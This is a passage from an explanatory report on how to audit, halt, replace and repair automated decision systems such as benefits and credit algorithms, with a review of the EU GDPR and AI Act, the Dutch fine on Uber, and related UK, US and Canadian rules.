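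Police can use random patrols in a similar way. Take the two districts from the urn model, where an officer finds a crime on 12% of visits to A and 10% of visits to B. If officers make 500 random visits to each, they should find about 60 crimes in A and 50 in B. A's share of the crimes found would then be about 55%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. If the software were sending 90% of patrols to A, the gap would be large enough to trigger a suspension, but the random visits could not reliably show that a 60% share was too high.

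Audits take weeks, so a system that makes thousands of decisions also needs a faster alarm. Knight did not compare the orders leaving its router with those going in, which would have revealed the fault even if nobody knew the cause. A benefits agency could monitor its daily refusals. If it normally refuses 500 of 1,000 applicants a day, chance will rarely change that number by more than about 30. A day with 600 refusals would justify a hold that afternoon, although the cause might be an unusual group of applicants. This alarm misses gradual changes and faults present from the start, such as Robodebt's.

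Legal errors need a different trigger. If a tribunal explains why a method is unlawful, the same problem affects everyone the agency has judged by that method, so one such ruling is enough to justify holding similar decisions until the agency appeals or changes the method. A successful appeal about one person's missing document is much weaker evidence of errors in other cases. A cluster of these appeals should prompt an extra audit, because their number depends partly on who complains.

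Open Rights Group's *Rights vulnerability* (2026), a report on AI in the UK public sector, proposes mandatory reporting of system malfunctions, especially those that cause harm. Such reports could also prompt audits. The proposal is meant to spare the public from having to find and prove each error, but it relies on someone inside the organization noticing and reporting the problem.

### Who can order the halt

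Independent authority matters most when the organization running the system doesn't bear the cost of its errors. Knight's mistakes cost it heavily, so it had a strong reason to stop, but its staff lacked clear instructions. A benefits agency may have a financial reason to keep its system running. If each wrongful refusal saves it $1,000, taking 30 days to decide whether to halt will save it $1.5 million in the example.

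Outsiders may be more willing to stop a system, but they depend on the agency for information. Australia's ombudsman failed to stop Robodebt partly because an official misled the investigation. An outside body therefore needs direct access to audit results. The US unemployment audits are only partly independent, because units within the state agencies carry them out.

One solution is to divide the authority to stop the system. The agency's own staff could hold decisions as soon as they saw a problem, without waiting for permission, and an outside body could order a halt and approve the restart. This proposal rests on argument, because past cases show that operators often keep harmful systems running but not which outside body would do better.

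### Fallback

An agency that has replaced its staff with software may have nobody to take over when the software is shut down. Johnson and colleagues report that after courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people's eligibility for care, officials scrambled to create a new process, which included training people to do the assessments. Johnson and colleagues recommend that organizations budget for a backup before they need one and limit how many other processes depend on the algorithm.

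The size of the backlog depends on where the agency places the stop. Suppose it has 40 trained reviewers who each work seven hours a day and spend half an hour on a case. Together they can decide 560 cases a day. If the agency halts the whole system, reviewers will have to decide all 1,000 daily cases, and the backlog will grow by 440 a day, reaching 13,200 after 30 working days. If the agency stops only the refusals, the reviewers can handle all 500 each day and approvals will continue without delay. The system may still approve some people wrongly, so stopping only refusals is a poor choice where a wrong approval is dangerous.

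Existing awards can also serve as a fallback. After an algorithm cut people's home-care benefits in Idaho, a settlement guaranteed that those affected would keep receiving their original budgets. This fallback requires no new assessment, but it doesn't help new applicants or people whose needs have increased.

Staff can also lose the skill to take over. Open Rights Group warns that sustained reliance on AI can erode public servants' expertise. The blind checks suggested earlier would also keep staff in practice. In the example, checking a random 5% of cases would take 25 hours of staff time a day, which fewer than four reviewers could cover.

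Auditors could use the same cases to check whether the fallback is better than the system. The evidence on bail judges shows that people can be less accurate than a formula. If auditors find that staff wrongly refuse 12% of applicants and the system 10%, replacing the system with those staff will increase the harm. A halt may still be necessary if the system is unlawful, but the agency would then need a better fallback. For errors of fact, the trigger should depend on both the system's error rate and how the system compares with its fallback.

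### Repair

After 100 days, the agency in the example has refused 50,000 people, 5,000 of them wrongly. If the cause is a faulty rule and the necessary data are on file, the agency can recalculate every case without waiting for appeals. If it has to reopen each file, at half an hour per case, the review would take 25,000 hours, or a year's work for about 15 full-time reviewers. O'Rourke points out that a wrongful refusal can cause hardship even if the agency later reverses it, because the person has to pay for rent, electricity and food in the meantime.

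The agency may therefore want to rank the files. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) tested a method that changes a person's race, sex or similar features to those of the favored group and scores the case again. If a rejection becomes an acceptance, the method flags the original decision for review. On public benchmark data, checking 5% of decisions this way found 55% of the people harmed, while selecting cases by group found 6%.

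This is evidence that the method sorts cases efficiently, but not that it finds wrong decisions in general. Barach defines harm by the same rescoring test, and the method misses any feature that stands in for race or sex unless the auditor includes it. The method also would not find someone the system refused because of a missing wage record. An agency could use it after an audit has found discrimination, but rank other kinds of errors by their likely cause and by how badly the person needed the benefit.

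Repair also includes the training data. If developers restart a system with a model trained on records that its wrong decisions produced, the new model may learn the same error. They need to know which version made each decision to remove or correct the affected records. Open Rights Group proposes that public bodies keep the data, models and logs when they buy AI from a company. Without these, an agency may be unable to repair past decisions after its contract ends.

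Fixing only the fault that caused an error may leave similar faults in place. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after test data entered live trading. It changed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders, and the much larger failure followed ten months later.

### Automatic suspension and expiry dates

Automatic suspension saves the time that officials would otherwise spend deciding whether to act. It is safest for steps that do little damage if the alarm is false. A benefits agency could set the following responses in advance:

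| Event | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| An audit is overdue | Stop retraining and hold refusals |
| Refusals jump in a single day | Hold refusals until someone finds the cause |
| One audit finds at least 30 errors in 400 refusals | Hold refusals and draw a second sample |
| The second sample also has at least 30 errors | Suspend the affected class, or all refusals if the errors are widespread |

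Approvals continue throughout, so a false alarm would not delay payments to people the system has found eligible. The agency would still need reviewers for the refusals it holds. The thresholds are illustrative, and a system that makes life-or-death decisions would need stricter ones.

An expiry date covers faults that none of these alarms detect. Open Rights Group proposes "sunset clauses" under which public-sector AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights would have to stop after a set period unless they received new approval. This reverses the default, in which a system continues until someone proves it should not. The group also wants separate approval whenever an agency uses a system for a new purpose.

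Expiry is slower than an audit. A fault that causes 50 wrong decisions a day could cause 18,250 if it appeared just after an annual approval and lasted until the next one. Shorter approval periods would reduce this number but add renewal work, so they make most sense for new or recently changed systems.

Renewal can also become a formality. Knight's chief executive signed an annual certificate about its risk controls in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements, and all believed the firm complied with the rule. A renewal based on recent audit results and a test of the fallback would be harder to approve by mistake. The fallback test is particularly important because an agency that cannot manage without its system will be under pressure to renew it regardless of the audit results.

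## What does the law now require?

European Union law covers automated decisions mainly through two regulations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts significant decisions that software makes about people without meaningful human involvement. The AI Act covers a list of high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, even if a person makes the final decision. Under the AI Act, the provider is the organization that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organization that uses it.

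| Power | Who holds it | Legal basis | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest a decision | The affected person | GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 |
| Get an explanation | The affected person | GDPR, Article 15, and AI Act, Article 86 | May 2018 and August 2026 |
| Override one output | Staff chosen by the deployer | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | December 2027 |
| Interrupt the system | Staff chosen by the deployer | AI Act, Article 14 | December 2027 |
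| Suspend use of the system | The deployer | AI Act, Article 26 | December 2027 |
| Correct, withdraw or disable the system | The provider | AI Act, Article 20 | December 2027 |
| Order correction or withdrawal | A national authority | AI Act, Articles 79 and 82 | August 2026 |
| Limit feedback loops | The provider | AI Act, Article 15 | December 2027 |

The December 2027 dates are for uses on the high-risk list, and many systems already on the market by then will be exempt.

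### Contesting a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects for a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of online credit as examples of similarly significant effects. An organization may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

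Public agencies usually rely on a law that authorizes the automated decision. Article 22 requires that law to include suitable safeguards, but it does not list a right to contest among them. Someone whose benefits an algorithm has cut may therefore have to depend on national law for an appeal. Article 22 applies regardless of the technology, so it would cover a fixed formula like Robodebt's as well as a trained model.

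The word "solely" limits the article most. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2017, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. These requirements resemble three of the four earlier conditions for effective review, but the guidelines set no minimum time. A clerk who confirms 300 refusals in a seven-hour day spends 84 seconds on each. That is probably a token review, but a regulator would have to prove it from the circumstances.

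Article 22 does not apply to a decision with real human involvement, so the person affected cannot use it to contest the outcome. Suppose a recruiter spends ten minutes on an application but trusts a misleading score. The rejected applicant can still ask the employer for their data and have mistakes corrected, but cannot use Article 22 to demand a new decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed one way around Article 22 of the GDPR. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had supplied a score to a bank that then refused a loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not have used Article 22 against the bureau, even though the bureau had calculated the score. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court did not specify how often a bank must follow a score to meet that test.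 A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 people below a cutoff probably meets it, but a bank that refuses 60 is a harder case.

A second ruling, C-203/22 of February 2025, concerned an Austrian mobile phone company that had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court decided that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much to disclose. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling that May and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

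The ruling gives people some of the evidence that Stewart considers necessary to contest a decision, but not a comparison with similar applicants.

The AI Act adds a right to have a decision explained, but no right to appeal it or have it reconsidered. Under *Article 86*, in the European Commission's text, a person can ask the deployer to explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, it also covers decisions in which a human took part.

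People can also complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Under *Article 85*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work, but it does not have to decide whether the complainant should have received the loan or the job. *Recital 170* of the Act's preamble states that EU and national law already provide effective remedies. That may be true for someone refused a public benefit, who can often go to a tribunal, but it is less convincing for a rejected job applicant, who may have no claim without evidence of discrimination.

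Under the guidelines, Article 22 is a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it, and the court took the same view in the SCHUFA case. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. The change would let companies rely on the contract ground even where a human could have made the decision.

The law that the EU adopted in July 2026 did not include the change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes that law as only the AI part of the Commission's package. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act and the rules on aviation and machinery, and leaves Article 22 as it was. In October 2026, Rijo still described the original Article 22 as the law.

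### The fine on Uber

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions under Article 22. The case began when 171 French drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organization. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French authority received the complaint in 2020 and passed the investigation to the Netherlands because Uber's European headquarters are there.

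The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarizes the Dutch authority's findings for 2018 to 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

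Uber disputes part of this account. Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, reports that the company said the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. The flagged behavior included taking detours to raise the fare and accepting trips the driver did not intend to complete. If Uber is right about permanent deactivations, the case may depend on whether a short suspension is serious enough for Article 22. A driver who normally earns €150 a day would lose €450 during a three-day suspension, which is a lot for many people. Uber has appealed, and no court had issued a final decision as of October 2026.

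The maximum fine is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that Uber's fine was about 1.85% of its turnover, or 46% of the maximum. The authority did not say how the fine was divided between the automated decisions and the lack of information.

The fine is large enough to give other companies a reason to change their systems, but it came six years after the drivers complained and four years after the conduct covered by the decision ended. The authority says Uber has stopped the violations. The fine does not repay drivers for lost income, so they would have to claim compensation separately.

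The case also does not settle how thorough a human review must be, because the authority found that there had been none. It is therefore unclear whether a company could lawfully respond by hiring staff to confirm every deactivation in a few seconds.

### Overriding a result

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build in an override, and the deployer chooses who can use it. Article 26, in the European Commission's text, requires those people to have competence, training, authority and support. Australia's aged-care department left the override button in its software but forbade staff to use it for ongoing home care. An agency that did this would probably breach Article 26 if the Act covered its system.

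The Act does not require the deployer to show that its reviewers catch errors. Article 14 requires that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but the experiments described earlier suggest that awareness alone often fails to prevent it. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organize their own staff, and neither article sets a minimum review time or protects an employee who overrides the system for good reasons.

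The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But national or EU lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider this requirement disproportionate, and a false match by the police can lead to a wrongful arrest.

### Stopping the system

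Article 14 requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". For a benefits system, this would presumably mean that existing payments continue while staff examine the refusals. The Act does not state this explicitly, and Article 14 does not specify when someone should press the button.

Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend a system if the deployer has reason to consider that using it as instructed may create a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. The definition of risk comes from product safety law, under which a product presents a risk if it could cause harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose.

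That definition is hard to apply to a system that makes many small mistakes. If an agency learns that 10% of its refusals are wrong, its lawyers could argue that this is acceptable because its staff used to make as many mistakes. The Act sets no error rate at which the agency must stop using the system. It also does not require random audits of refusals, so an agency that never checks them may never have a reason to suspend the system.

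The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. A bank satisfies this duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. Those rules mainly protect the bank's financial soundness, which a wrongful refusal rarely threatens.

*Article 20* sets a different trigger for the provider, which must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system if it has reason to consider that the system breaches the Act. If a system complies with the Act but still makes harmful mistakes, the provider must investigate the risk once it knows of it and inform the authorities. Providers earn money from a system as long as it stays on the market, so they have a reason to interpret "breach" narrowly.

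Outside authorities have stronger powers. Article 79 requires a market surveillance authority to evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. If it finds a breach, it must order the company or agency responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company or agency fails to do so, the authority must itself restrict or prohibit the system. Article 82 lets the authority demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

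The Robodebt case lacked this kind of independent authority, but such an authority may act slowly. Article 79 sets no deadline for the evaluation. In the earlier example, an agency that makes 50 wrong decisions a day would make about 1,000 more during the 15 working days allowed for correction alone. The authority also has to learn of the problem first, largely from complaints and from reports by the deployer and provider.

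The Act is weakest on fallback and repair. Under Article 15, providers may include "backup or fail-safe plans" but do not have to. The articles on correction and withdrawal do not require deployers to reopen past decisions. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Robodebt refunds began about five years after the scheme did, so logs kept for only six months would have covered about the last tenth of that period.

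### Preventing feedback loops

The AI Act is unusual in naming feedback loops directly. For high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Providers must also address any remaining loops with appropriate mitigation measures. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) argue that Article 15 has received little attention and analyze its legal challenges and shortcomings.

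It can be difficult to decide which systems "continue to learn". A credit model that updates itself every night clearly does, but a hiring model that stays fixed for three years, until the vendor replaces it with one trained on the people the old model selected, may not. Both can reinforce their own errors. Article 10 of the Act partly fills this gap by requiring providers to examine their training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, so it would apply when the vendor trained the replacement.

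Some feedback loops probably fall outside the Act. Its high-risk list covers law enforcement tools that assess people, so it probably does not include software that only forecasts where crime will happen, the best-studied example of a feedback loop. The Act's preamble also excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. That would exclude a simple benefits formula that lowers its own future inputs, though the Act does cover some more complex rule-based software, such as expert systems.

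Even when the duty applies, the Act does not specify a method. A lender could approve some applicants at random, give more weight to rare cases or stop retraining, and any of these might count as mitigation. This flexibility is reasonable because different loops need different remedies. But a provider could also cite a step that does little, and the Act does not require providers to measure whether errors grow from one version to the next.

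Article 15 requires providers to state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. But as the previous section showed, recorded accuracy can rise while wrongful refusals increase. A provider could therefore report its recorded accuracy truthfully without revealing the increase, unless it also tested the system on people the system would have refused.

The 2026 amending regulation makes it easier to look for bias. In exceptional cases, a new Article 4a lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias when other data is not enough. For deployers, it specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence future inputs. Providers and deployers must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, and cannot give other parties access to it. These limits protect privacy, but they may hinder the comparison of several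 employers' systems that Bone and colleagues proposed. Article 4a explicitly creates no new duty for deployers to look for bias.

### Delays and exemptions

The duties on override, suspension and feedback loops were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council said the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

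The exemption for existing systems may matter more than the delay. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems on the market before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, not just the copies already sold. If a vendor sells its first copy of a hiring system in November 2027, an employer could buy the same system in 2030, and neither company would have the Act's high-risk duties as long as the design stayed the same. This gives vendors a reason to release systems before the deadline and to avoid redesigning them afterwards, even to fix a fault.

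The amended article and its preamble do not specify whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change in design. If retraining does not count, a self-reinforcing system could behave very differently after 50 rounds of it and remain exempt.

Providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply with the EU AI Act by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. Until then, people affected by these systems have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

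artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, an online copy of the Act, says the right to an explanation starts on 2 August 2026, and the amending regulation did not postpone it. But the regulation did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027. The authorities' power to order corrections also starts on 2 August 2026, but most of the duties they would enforce against high-risk systems do not apply yet.

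### The United Kingdom, California, Colorado and Canada

The UK has moved from restricting automated decisions to allowing them with safeguards. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026. An organization can now make significant decisions automatically without showing that a contract, law or consent justifies them, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data. The organization must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

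The UK rules let organizations automate more decisions than the EU's do, but they can give people stronger protection afterwards, because the right to contest a decision does not depend on which legal ground the organization uses. Like the EU's rules, they don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, and they don't require anyone to halt a system that makes many mistakes.

California's privacy regulator approved rules on automated decisions in July 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules don't apply to public agencies. They cover decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. A business must generally let people opt out of the automated process unless it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. For some hiring and work decisions, it need not offer either if the system works as intended and does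 not unlawfully discriminate.

An opt-out has to be used before the decision, so it may help someone who knows that the software is likely to misjudge them, but most people cannot know this in advance. An appeal comes after the decision, which makes it more useful to a person who has just received a surprising refusal. Letting the business choose which to offer costs it less, but it may choose whichever one fewer people will use.

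Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, went further on appeals. It gave anyone who received an adverse decision about a job, loan or similar matter the right to correct wrong data and to appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the act also covered systems that were only a substantial factor in a human decision. In 2025, after failing to agree on a rewrite, legislators postponed the act's start from February to June 2026. The 2024 text is therefore a useful model of a broader right to appeal, but it may not match what Colorado companies must do now.

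Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which its Treasury Board issued in 2019, binds federal agencies rather than companies. It covers rule-based systems as well as machine learning, so it would apply to a formula like Robodebt's. An agency first rates a system's likely impact from one to four. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision, and the agency needs a contingency plan or backup in case the system becomes unavailable. The agency must also monitor outcomes and tell people how to challenge a decision.

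The directive comes closer than the AI Act to requiring a working fallback, but it is an internal policy that the government must enforce against itself. It instructs agencies to tell people about existing appeals and does not create new ones.

### Burden and token compliance

Critics of these laws object that the duties burden useful systems and that organizations can comply without protecting anyone.

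The first objection has influenced the EU. The amending regulation states that delays in preparing standards and setting up authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also simplifies paperwork for small and medium-sized companies. Rules can harm people as well as companies if they discourage a system that would make fewer mistakes than the staff it replaces, and the bail studies show that such a system is possible. But the regulation's argument is mostly about timing. Missing standards are a good reason to give companies more time, but a weaker reason to exempt an unchanged system indefinitely.

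The second objection has better evidence, at least for human review. Organizations benefit under Article 22 from adding a person to the process, but the experiments described earlier show that reviewers often follow bad advice. The requirement that human involvement be meaningful answers this objection only if regulators test whether the involvement is meaningful. They could do so with practice cases that contain known errors, as suggested earlier, but none of the laws above requires this.

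Both objections can apply to the same duty. If an organization refuses 10,000 people a year, five-minute reviews of every refusal take about 830 hours, and few people benefit if the reviewers defer to the system. The random audit of 400 refusals described earlier takes 200 hours, about a quarter of the time. It corrects only the cases in the sample, so it is useful only if someone must act on the result. But it gives a regulator evidence that is harder to fake than a record that a human approved every case.

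A small lender with 200 refusals a year would have to review every file for the same audit, and the result would still be less certain. Lighter rules for small organizations are therefore reasonable, though a vendor that serves many of them could pool their cases.

EU law leaves some room for such audits. Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyze data on how their systems perform after release, and the Commission must publish guidance on this by 2 September 2027. The guidance could recommend random checks of refusals and measurements across successive versions of a model. It will include a template for monitoring plans, but companies won't have to use the template, because the amending regulation removed the Commission's power to make one binding.
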